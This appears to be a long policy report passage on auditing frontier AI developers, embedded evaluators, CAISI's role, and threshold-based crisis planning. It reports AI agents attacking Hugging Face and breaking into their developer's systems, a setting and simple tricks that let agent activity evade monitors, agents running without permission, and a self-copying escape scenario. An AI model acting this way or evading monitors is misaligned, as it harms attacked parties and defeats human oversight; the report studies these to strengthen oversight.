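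Most frameworks also lack an internal audit function, a team that checks other teams' work and does not answer to them, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for it. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues assessed documents rather than practice, so some companies may have auditors their frameworks do not mention. Still, an outside auditor could more easily check a company that already kept its own record of broken rules.

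### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for outside audits. Several of its authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in creating demand. The plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. It leaves out broader effects on the economy and society.

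Auditors would examine the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues worry about what they call abstraction errors, where an auditor assesses one part of a company correctly but misjudges the whole. For example, a company's public chatbot might have excellent safeguards while an internal version with wider permissions has few. Someone might relax a filter the week after the audit. Two systems that are safe separately might be dangerous when one can give the other instructions. A company could also protect its public service well but keep the model's weights on a poorly secured server.

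How much an audit can rule out depends on how long it lasts and what the auditors can see. The plan therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels, each of which relies less on trust than the one below it.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; auditors query several versions of one system and see some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Undisclosed systems; differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
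| 2, moderate | Several months; partial access to models' inner workings, plus logs, computing records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that relies on compromised monitoring or collusion between several parties |
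| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on the chips themselves and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, an auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A minister could cite this when discussing that system but would learn very little about the company's other models. At level 2, the auditor could confirm that the company's own test results were correct and it followed its release procedure for a particular model. That conclusion still depends on the sampled areas being typical and the company not actively lying. Level 4 is for cases where nobody can assume this, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

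Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. In January, they thought level 2 would be possible by mid-2026, while levels 3 and 4 needed research and might be ready in 2027 if investment began quickly. They very roughly estimate that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. For the smallest company that would owe quarterly summaries under the FRONTIER Act, a $1 million audit would add only about 0.3% to yearly AI spending, so cost is a weak reason to refuse one.

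An audit can go out of date within days. Under the plan, each report would list the conditions its findings depend on, such as the model version and the safeguards in use, and the findings would lapse if those conditions changed. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, hold extra reviews after releases and incidents, and use software to watch for changes in settings. But nobody has agreed how large a change must be before a finding lapses. Companies would need constant re-auditing if the threshold were too low, while too high a threshold could let them rely on findings about systems they no longer run.

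### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes keeping independent evaluators inside the company, where they could see such changes as they happen. Developers would give them the same access as employees who do similar risk work. The evaluators would normally work in the developer's offices, use its computers, question its staff and attend relevant meetings.

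One argument for working on site is that some weaknesses are visible only in a live system. In METR's test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March, for example, changing a single setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the monitors then ignored it. METR thought that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to find this weakness. Working on site is also safer than giving auditors sensitive access over the internet, because the company can keep the material on its own machines.

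Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what limits it places on them, and whether its models behave as intended during training and use. For monitoring, evaluators would check what share of important activity the monitors cover, how often they recognise harmful behaviour, and whether a warning reaches somebody in time. High coverage can be misleading. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

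They also want the assessment to be continuous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used their main message board mostly over six days, from 8 to 13 July. If evaluators visited for three weeks in every 91-day quarter, an episode of that length starting on a random day would overlap with a visit only about 29% of the time. Evaluators could read the logs afterwards, but by then the damage might be done.

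The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter, including their evidence, the limits of their access and any recommendations the developer had not carried out. The developer could correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but could not remove findings merely because they were embarrassing. The evaluators would have the final say on the text and would state whether any redactions affected their conclusions.

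Developers have reasons to hesitate. Evaluators will overhear things outside their remit, and employees may tell them more in conversation than they would put in writing. Findings could also end up in court, as when a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues mention one way to encourage participation, an exit clause that would let a developer block publication. This would serve the public badly, because developers would be most likely to block the reports that found serious problems.

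Amodei has nevertheless committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with ongoing access, including desks and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised evaluators employee-like access. Both promises are voluntary, and METR's list of its work up to 5 November includes no permanent placement at either company.

### What outside reviewers have found

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary customers as of December 2025. They regard METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models as one of the first level-1 audits.

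METR also did much of the deeper auditing in 2026. It read the unredacted version of a later Anthropic report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and assessed four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's list also includes a test of OpenAI's monitoring that METR published in October.

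| What METR reviewed in 2026 | Access | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other material | The report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places |
| Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents | One evaluator for three weeks | Several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about |
| Internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Models that the companies shared, questionnaires and other private information | Agents could plausibly have started running without human knowledge or permission |
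| Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | Three evaluators on site for six days; about 1,300 transcripts | How the agents organised the attack; fake entries in about 7% of transcripts |
| OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour | Two evaluators for three weeks | A number of previously unknown weaknesses |

The work at Anthropic suggests that even a small review can be useful. Besides the faulty setting, the evaluator found that the monitors missed agents started by other agents, and that simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors even after a warning about the attack. Anthropic fixed the gap in coverage within 24 hours. But one person found all this in three weeks while examining only part of the monitoring system, so other flaws probably remain.

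The Hugging Face investigation went deeper but gave OpenAI considerable control. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official window as 26 June to 13 July, though almost every transcript it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Under either window, the investigation did not cover the irregular activity OpenAI had detected in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of its investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

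OpenAI could also remove any private information from the published report apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The investigators could not question the model that led the attack. Their first set of transcripts was incomplete, but OpenAI supplied more when they pointed this out. They spent six days on site instead of the planned two.

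METR acknowledged that, while drafting the report, its staff knew harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgements about editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. This candour makes the report easier to trust, but it also shows that dependence on access can influence even an honest reviewer who takes no fee.

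None of the reviews in the table covered xAI or a Chinese developer. The evidence comes from companies that agreed to take part, and companies with more to hide are less likely to agree.

### How many runs an auditor must check

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's internal agents obey a rule, such as never changing their own permissions. If a share *p* of all runs break the rule, a random sample of *n* runs will contain at least one of them with probability

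1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Runs that break the rule | Runs checked | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

Finding no breaches in a sample of 100 runs is weak evidence that a company follows a rule. It shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of runs break the rule, so a company with 100,000 runs a day could still have almost 3,000 breaches a day. Finding none in a sample of 3,000 lowers the limit to about 0.1%, or about 100 breaches a day.

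Checking that many runs may be expensive. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. That is about $300 per transcript, so checking 3,000 would cost around $920,000, nearly as much as the low estimate for a level-2 audit. Most runs are probably much shorter than those in the Hugging Face attack and would cost less to check. But reviewers also miss some breaches. If they recognise only half of the breaches they read, they need about 6,000 runs for the same 95% chance.

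The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of selection, so it fails if the company picks the sample. Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs break the rule. A dishonest company could remove those 200 and let the auditor choose from the other 9,800, and the auditor would find no violations even after reading all of them.

An honest company can produce a similar error. Suppose it leaves out 500 of the 10,000 runs in a testing programme because it stores them separately, and 180 of the programme's 200 breaches happened in those runs. The remaining 9,500 runs contain only 20 breaches, so the chance that a random sample of 100 runs includes at least one breach falls from 87% to 19%. Records were also incomplete in the Hugging Face case, where METR and Redwood Research estimated that technical interruptions had left about 10% of agent activity out of the transcripts.

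The auditor therefore needs a complete list of runs and should draw the sample without the company's help. The auditor can check the list against a separate record, such as computing use. If the listed runs account for 900,000 chip-hours and the company's machines logged a million, the auditor should find out what used the other 100,000. The auditor should also search the riskiest runs for breaches. This will usually catch more breaches than random sampling, but it cannot show how common they are.

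### Who pays and who is qualified

Companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors, which gives an auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want AI auditors' pay to be independent of the audit's result, lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, and staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Even under these rules, an auditor would still have a reason to please the client, because it would want to be hired again.

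ARI goes further and proposes that developers pay into a fund, run by the regulator, that would pay the auditors. No auditor could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and auditors would rotate. In a mature market, each developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. If the two reached very different conclusions, the regulator would investigate. The second auditor is probably the most valuable of these safeguards, because a developer that found a lenient auditor would still be audited by one it had not chosen.

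A revenue cap is harder to apply. In some other fields, the benchmark is 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees from any one client. At 15%, an auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size, and there are not many more frontier developers than that. Auditors could also work for smaller AI companies, or the regulator could set a higher cap.

METR refused payment from OpenAI, and it doesn't need developers' fees because it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it still needs developers to give it access. Bank supervision offers a better model, because US law gives examiners the power to inspect banks, so a bank can't shut them out over a critical report. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. For a year after leaving the agency,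 certain senior examiners cannot take a job at a bank they supervised. ARI wants a similar standing team of government examiners for AI developers.

Auditors who work in a developer's building for years can grow too friendly with the people they inspect. Rotating auditors reduces this risk, but each newcomer has to learn a complicated set of systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the auditors' off-site coworkers could review the findings when rotation is impractical.

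Both comparisons are limited because financial auditors can check accounts against detailed standards, while AI auditors have few standards beyond each company's own promises. Much of the public also thinks a clean financial audit guarantees that there is no fraud, a problem specialists call the expectations gap. People could easily misread AI audits in the same way, which is a good reason to print the assurance level on every report.

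Qualified auditors are also scarce. ARI lists five types of risk, so examining each twice per cycle would mean ten examinations per developer, or 60 for six developers. METR published only about ten reviews and evaluations of developers between January and early November 2026. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers, pairing specialists with large accounting firms, and accrediting auditors. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron. ARI would have government examiners do all the work until enough accredited private auditors exist, so its plan would still work without them, but the government would have to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more.

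### Keeping sensitive access secure

Giving outside evaluators deep access to AI models creates new opportunities for theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) matches six types of evaluator access with seven security risks, including stolen models, stolen passwords and access that continues after an evaluation ends. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published the paper with support from Google. The paper recommends giving evaluators only the access a task requires, for a limited time, and planning on the assumption that an intruder will get in.

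Attackers have targeted the evaluator METR, which disclosed two incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, they probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a key to an unreleased model would have been far more valuable to them.

Auditing on the developer's premises reduces this risk but may let staff see the auditor's test questions. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which the auditor cannot take the model and the company cannot see or influence the tests. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software designed for this, but only on small systems outside normal use. Until it works on larger systems, auditors could save some questions for later visits.

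Charnock and colleagues also point out that an evaluator who must wait before joining a competitor may pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee who can join one immediately. This is a fair answer to companies that already trust thousands of staff with the same information.

### Narrow scope and findings without consequences

A developer that sets the scope of an audit can direct auditors towards its strengths. Under the January plan, auditors could widen an inquiry when they found something unexpected, and their reports would list what they had not examined and why. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant requests for more information by default and explain any refusal. Under either proposal, OpenAI could still have kept the events of May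 out of the Hugging Face investigation, but METR could have reported the refusal and treated it as a warning sign.

Developers also need to act on what auditors find. Anthropic repaired its monitoring quickly, but METR's public report on the work described no procedure to follow if the company refused. Charnock and colleagues would make a named senior employee responsible for responding and have the company publish its plans for each recommendation. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments, as customers, require audits before buying AI for health or defence. This requirement would give a developer no reason to act if it sells nothing to governments or keeps its best models for internal use.

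ARI would let only the government impose binding penalties, and passing an audit would never protect a developer from being sued. Illinois has made a start by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But the auditor checks compliance with a law that ARI believes does not guarantee an adequate safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every audit.

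## Getting findings to the people who decide

Even thorough audits, test results, company reports and forecasts achieve little if nobody with the power to act hears about them in time. A finding can be held by the wrong agency, be too secret to pass on, arrive late, or be written in language that a minister can't follow. Even a clear, timely finding may change nothing if nobody has worked out what to do about it.

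### From a test result to a minister

Suppose that on 1 March testers at CAISI find that an unreleased model can take over a simulated hospital network in four out of ten attempts. The developer plans to release the model on 31 March.

The finding starts at CAISI, which tests models, but CISA is the agency that helps hospitals defend their networks, and the testers need a week to find the right person there. Something similar happened with Mythos Preview. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress reported that CISA still didn't have access to the model weeks after its release. Meanwhile, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had called bank chief executives to a hurried meeting.

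Secrecy causes the next delay. The test relied on a software flaw that the NSA keeps classified, and hospital managers have no security clearance, so officials take ten days to agree on a version they can share with them. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks such problems may be much harder than gathering the intelligence.

By 18 March CISA has a report it can pass on, but the report is too technical for the health secretary. It gives a success rate of 40%, with a plausible range from 12% to 74%. The health secretary needs to know whether a criminal gang could shut down a real hospital, and how many hospitals run the vulnerable software. Rewriting the report and getting senior officials to approve it takes until 29 March, and those officials may remove the most useful parts. According to the Institute for Progress, briefings to American policymakers are infrequent and tend to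 be "high-level and sanitized".

The secretary reads the summary on 2 April, two days after the release. No step took more than 11 days. An earlier briefing might not have helped much, because the secretary has no money set aside for repairs, no power to delay the model and no agreed warning to send to hospitals.

Findings can also get stuck inside a company. If a board meets every 91 days and staff save a finding for the next meeting, directors will hear about it 45 days later on average. That is longer than the 42 days Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before the company announced it. The executives who prepare the board's papers may also play down a result that threatens a launch. A company could avoid both problems by requiring testers to send any result above a set level straight to a named director within a day.

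### CAISI's staff, budget and place in government

CAISI is the obvious office to shorten this path in the United States, but it is small and unsettled. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 budget year, and its share of a loan from a federal technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. The story calls the centre "tiny" but gives no headcount. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 42, if CAISI spent all of its money on technical staff.

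CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has filled in since. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The main proposals for its future predate the new name and use the old one.

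In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House's science and cyber chiefs. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move could get findings to the president's advisers much faster. Critics told the Associated Press that it could also let political staff alter or suppress results that embarrass the technology industry. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. American car safety testing is a better arrangement because government researchers publish crash-test results and also use them to set national standards.

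The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced on 4 October will coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The announcement doesn't give it a role in testing models, so it will depend on CAISI and other agencies for evidence. It could have helped in the hospital example, because a coordinator with access to the president could have told CAISI and CISA to talk to each other on the first day. One of its members runs the federal personnel office, which might help with hiring.

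### Two plans for a stronger CAISI

IFP and OpenAI both want CAISI to have more money and a shorter route to senior officials.

| | CAISI in late 2026 | IFP's plan | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | At least $84 million | "Sufficient", with no figure |
| Staff | Probably a few dozen at most | 184 | No figure; faster hiring, competitive pay and temporary posts for industry experts |
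| Route to decision makers | Informal reporting to a White House office | Direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official | Director reports to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official |
| View inside companies | Voluntary testing agreements | Staff placed in the companies | Compulsory tests before release, plus regular assessments by outside bodies that CAISI certifies |
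| Power to stop a release | None | None proposed | None |

The Institute for Progress budgets $10.2 million of its $84 million for sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry. CAISI's entire appropriation for 2026 is slightly less than that $10.2 million, which helps explain why briefings are rare.

IFP regards CAISI's autonomy as more important than its size. It wants the Commerce Department to lead on frontier AI, with CAISI as the central source of expertise. CAISI would send findings about biology to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about hacking to the NSA and CISA, and about financial risks to the Treasury. In the hospital example, this would save most of the first week. Staff placed in companies could also learn about a model while developers were still building it. The plan would have CAISI sign contracts with developers to support their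 safety work, for example by subsidising computing power. This seems unwise, because CAISI might then hesitate to criticise a company whose work it was funding.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would eventually make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

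The Institute for Security and Technology argues that letting models go on sale untested after a 30-day deadline makes a "mandatory" test closer to advice, and that the rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI can run two 30-day tests at once and five developers submit models in the same week, three of the models could go on sale untested. The institute suggests a time-limited extension instead. An extra 30 days would let CAISI test two more models, leaving one untested.

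OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, but there are no agreed ways yet to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. The critique also warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws before those measures existed, there could be years with no working rules. CAISI would also develop its measurements together with the companies it measures, which could let them influence what counts as dangerous. The institute wants CAISI to publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final say. It also suggests that government staff could assess the roughly five frontier developers, without waiting for a private assessment industry to grow.

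Neither plan fully solves the pay problem. Federal salaries top out at around $250,000, far less than AI companies offer, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. OpenAI's proposal for faster hiring would not close that gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a research centre outside the civil service. Such a centre could pay more, but its findings would have to pass through one more organisation before reaching a minister.

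Congress has moved cautiously. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also cap the number of technical experts CAISI can hire.

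### The British comparison

Britain already has something close to the organisation that IFP wants in its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has a budget of about $80 million, judging by the Associated Press's comparison. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its findings start inside a ministry whose head sits in the cabinet, although they still have to reach ministers in other departments, such as health and finance. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before release. It has also hired excellent technical staff despite paying less than private companies, so lower pay may not prevent an American equivalent from doing the same.

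Britain's weakness comes earlier, in getting access to models. UK AISI has no legal power to demand them, and it lost early access for 17 days in the autumn after the White House intervened. A good route to ministers is of little use if the institute has no models to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should also help set standards for firms that check AI systems used in critical infrastructure. Government departments could act on findings about those systems by refusing to buy any that failed.

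### Thresholds with prepared responses

Officials can save time by deciding before a finding arrives how they will respond to it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes "if-then commitments", in which a dangerous ability above a set threshold triggers a particular response. The people who write the commitment don't have to predict when a model will reach the threshold.

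In the hospital example, officials could agree on what to do if a model takes over the simulated network in at least three of ten attempts. CAISI would tell CISA within a day, and CISA would warn hospitals within two more days. The health department would release $50 million for repairs, and the commerce secretary would decide within a week whether to ask for a delay. Officials would have to settle the clearances, the wording and the budget in advance.

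IFP wants CAISI to draft guidelines of this kind for AI research automation. If automated research crossed a risk threshold, officials and companies would consider moving researchers and computing power into safety work, defences and wider use of existing models. The guidelines would be voluntary, and IFP thinks most of their value would come from the joint planning. Planning would probably save time in a crisis, but a company could still ignore the guidelines when following them became expensive.

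People may also disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold, as with Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers have set quite different thresholds and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm when a model crosses one. Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has also made any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking verifiable measures.

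### When most warnings are wrong

Prepared responses depend on warnings, and even a good indicator gives many false warnings if the danger is rare. Suppose an indicator catches 80% of dangerous jumps in AI capability and gives a false warning in 10% of quarters without a jump. Forecasters put the chance of a jump at 5% per quarter.

In 1,000 such quarters there would be 50 jumps, and the indicator would catch 40 of them. It would also give 95 false alarms in the other 950 quarters. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

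(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

An alarm that is wrong 70% of the time can still be useful. When it goes off, the probability of a jump rises from 5% to 30%, and after a quarter without an alarm, it falls to about 1%. Responding to an alarm is worthwhile if the response costs less than about 30% of the loss it would prevent in a real emergency. The table illustrates this with invented costs.

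| Response | Cost | Loss prevented if the jump is real | Average gain after an alarm | Average gain at the usual 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency exercise and up-to-date contact lists | $1 million | $40 million | $11 million | $1 million |
| Urgent repairs to hospital software | $50 million | $400 million | $69 million | −$30 million |
| Two-week delay to a release | $100 million | $500 million | $48 million | −$75 million |
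| Six-month shutdown of a widely used model | $2 billion | $4 billion | −$815 million | −$1.8 billion |

Repairs and a short delay are worth their cost after an alarm but not in an ordinary quarter. One alarm isn't enough to justify the shutdown, but if a second, independent test of the same quality also gives an alarm, the chance of a real jump rises to 77%, and the shutdown gains about $1.1 billion on average. Officials could start the repairs at once, delay the release for two weeks, and run the second test during the delay. If the two tests shared a flaw, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

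The results also depend on the 5% estimate, and forecasters have often been wrong about AI. If the true chance is 2%, only 14% of alarms would be correct. The hospital repairs would still be narrowly worthwhile, with an average gain of $6 million, but the delay would not.

False alarms can also make people stop listening. Even if the indicator works as designed, there is about a 35% chance that its first three alarms will all be false. Officials should tell ministers this before the first alarm, because after three false alarms it will sound like an excuse.

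### Preparing for many futures

The emergency exercise in the table is worth its cost even at the usual 5% chance of a jump. Capability-based planning, which defence planners have used for decades, is a way to find preparations like this. Planners imagine many different emergencies, ask what a government would need to be able to do in each, and give priority to abilities that help in many of them.

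The usual alternative is to rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the worst ones. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years.

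The time limit is a problem for any defence that takes longer than two years to build. If a secure network for sharing test results takes three years to build, and officials expect the danger in three years, the danger will enter the assessment a year too late. The likelihood limit is a problem because no evidence could show whether a new kind of AI disaster has a yearly chance of one in 50,000, which would qualify, or one in 200,000, which would not. Some forecasts put severe AI risks far above the limit, but the assessment would include those risks only if officials accepted the forecasts.

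The researchers instead built a set of scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each group they varied three features, including whether anyone intended the harm. In one possible scenario, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Without estimating how likely this is, planners can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let it order the cloud company to shut the machines down.

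For each scenario, the researchers then asked whether an ability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated each ability's effectiveness and harmful side effects. In a pilot covering 13 of 65 abilities, they judged that governments would need to prepare 12 in advance. Coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. When the researchers considered only abilities that could change the course of a crisis, the ability to contain a model already in use ranked first.

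Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 abilities at once. If each of those 12 had an independent 90% chance of being ready, all 12 would be ready only 28% of the time (0.9^12). A government that prepares most of the abilities may therefore still fail.

These results are tentative because the research team assigned the ratings itself, with at most two per judgement, and different scenarios could change the order. The method also gives no guidance on when to act, so it works best alongside thresholds for action. Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with two steps that need few resources: choosing a lead agency for each type of crisis, and checking that officials already have trusted contacts at AI companies and allied regulators. Britain could add AI scenarios to its National Capabilities Assessment, which tested 23 emergency response abilities in 2026.

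### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to regulation. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now, but to gather information, hire experts and create flexible legal powers in case they need to act later. Their main argument is that recruiting specialists and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late to respond well. The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock describe the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 as roughly equivalent to asking five companies to send one email every few months.

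The case for a better-informed government differs for each side of the debate over regulation. Opponents of regulation should want a competent government because an unprepared one may panic and regulate badly. Supporters of strict rules should remember how poorly governments predict technology. The personal computer made a 1992 American law on home audio recording mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. These supporters can also back better information now while they campaign for stricter rules.

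Winter and Bullock go further and argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparations, even on a measure with a 95% chance of being useless. This argument is less convincing, because similar reasoning could justify nearly any project with a small chance of helping, and money cannot quickly create more experts.

The more serious objection is that gathering information can become a substitute for acting. A minister who wants to avoid a hard choice can always ask for another report. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if serious dangers appear, and they would have governments regulate once the need becomes clear. But people who disagree about AI will also disagree about when that is. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly points out that audits and disclosure can reveal that a company has broken its promises, but do not bind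 the company unless there are consequences.

Governments also lose some options by waiting, such as the chance to keep a dangerous model's weights off the internet. After President Biden's order of October 2023, the Commerce Department took more than ten months just to propose its reporting rule. An ability like Mythos Preview's could appear in downloadable models about five and a half months after a developer's staff first use it. If officials started drafting a rule that first day and worked at the same speed, criminals could download a model with that ability nearly five months before the rule was proposed.

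A legislature could reduce this risk by passing rules in advance that take effect only when a model crosses a threshold, an approach Winter and Bullock also favour. It could also set a date by which officials must either propose rules or explain publicly why none are needed yet.

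## How proposed frameworks divide the work, and how to test them for gaps

A rule that takes effect at a threshold works only if somebody checks whether the threshold has been reached. A government therefore has to divide monitoring, forecasting and oversight among specific offices, and any division can leave gaps. The three terms are common in writing about AI, but no well-known framework seems to divide the work under exactly those names, and authors group the terms differently.

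### Where the three terms appear

*AI policy should prioritize visibility into trajectories* is one of the closest matches. It is a forum post from the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The post calls for more funding to measure what models can do and to forecast progress, and for developers to report their internal test results. It also proposes that hospitals and cloud companies watch for early signs of danger, such as a patient with an artificial virus or an AI system that copies itself. It argues that people disagree about AI policy largely because they expect different futures, so shared evidence would reduce disagreement. The post calls its proposals a "laundry list" and does not argue that the list is complete.

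*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also discusses monitoring and forecasting together. It covers improvements that come from something other than a better model, such as giving an existing model more computing power while it works on a problem. It warns that safety decisions can't yet rely on forecasts. Some changes, including the spread of AI through society, are hard to measure even in the present, so forecasters have no baseline for them.

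Other frameworks classify monitoring differently. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an agenda for AI safety research, groups audits and forecasting under risk assessment but puts monitoring under control, next to intervention. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews. It treats monitoring as one part of oversight, in which people audit a model before deployment, monitor it in operation and investigate incidents afterwards.

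Part of this disagreement is about what people are monitoring. Taylor and colleagues mean monitoring an AI system at work, whereas a minister who monitors AI development is watching the companies. A legislature that confused the two could fund excellent monitoring of chatbots and still not learn about the next model being developed.

Research on company boards has a similar problem. A 2017 review by Cullen and Brennan, cited in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), found that some authors use "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably. Cullen and Brennan separated the three and concluded that a board cannot do all of them. Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for measures that act on a system before or during its operation, such as a filter that blocks a dangerous answer. They use "oversight" for governance and for review after the event, which includes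 audits.

### What other frameworks divide

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) divides the technical work of governing AI into six capacities. Four of them are assessing AI systems, getting access to them, verifying claims about them and keeping them secure. Each of these applies to four objects (data, computing hardware, models and deployment), which gives 16 combinations, such as verifying what data a developer used for training. The other two capacities, turning policy goals into technical requirements and monitoring the wider development of AI, span all four objects.

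In this scheme, forecasting is one problem within the monitoring of AI development. Reuel and colleagues state that the capacities they list overlap and are not exhaustive. They also don't list companies' internal processes separately, because the difficulties there are mostly not technical. An auditor would need to add these processes, since whether staff really review AI-written code, for example, is central to oversight.

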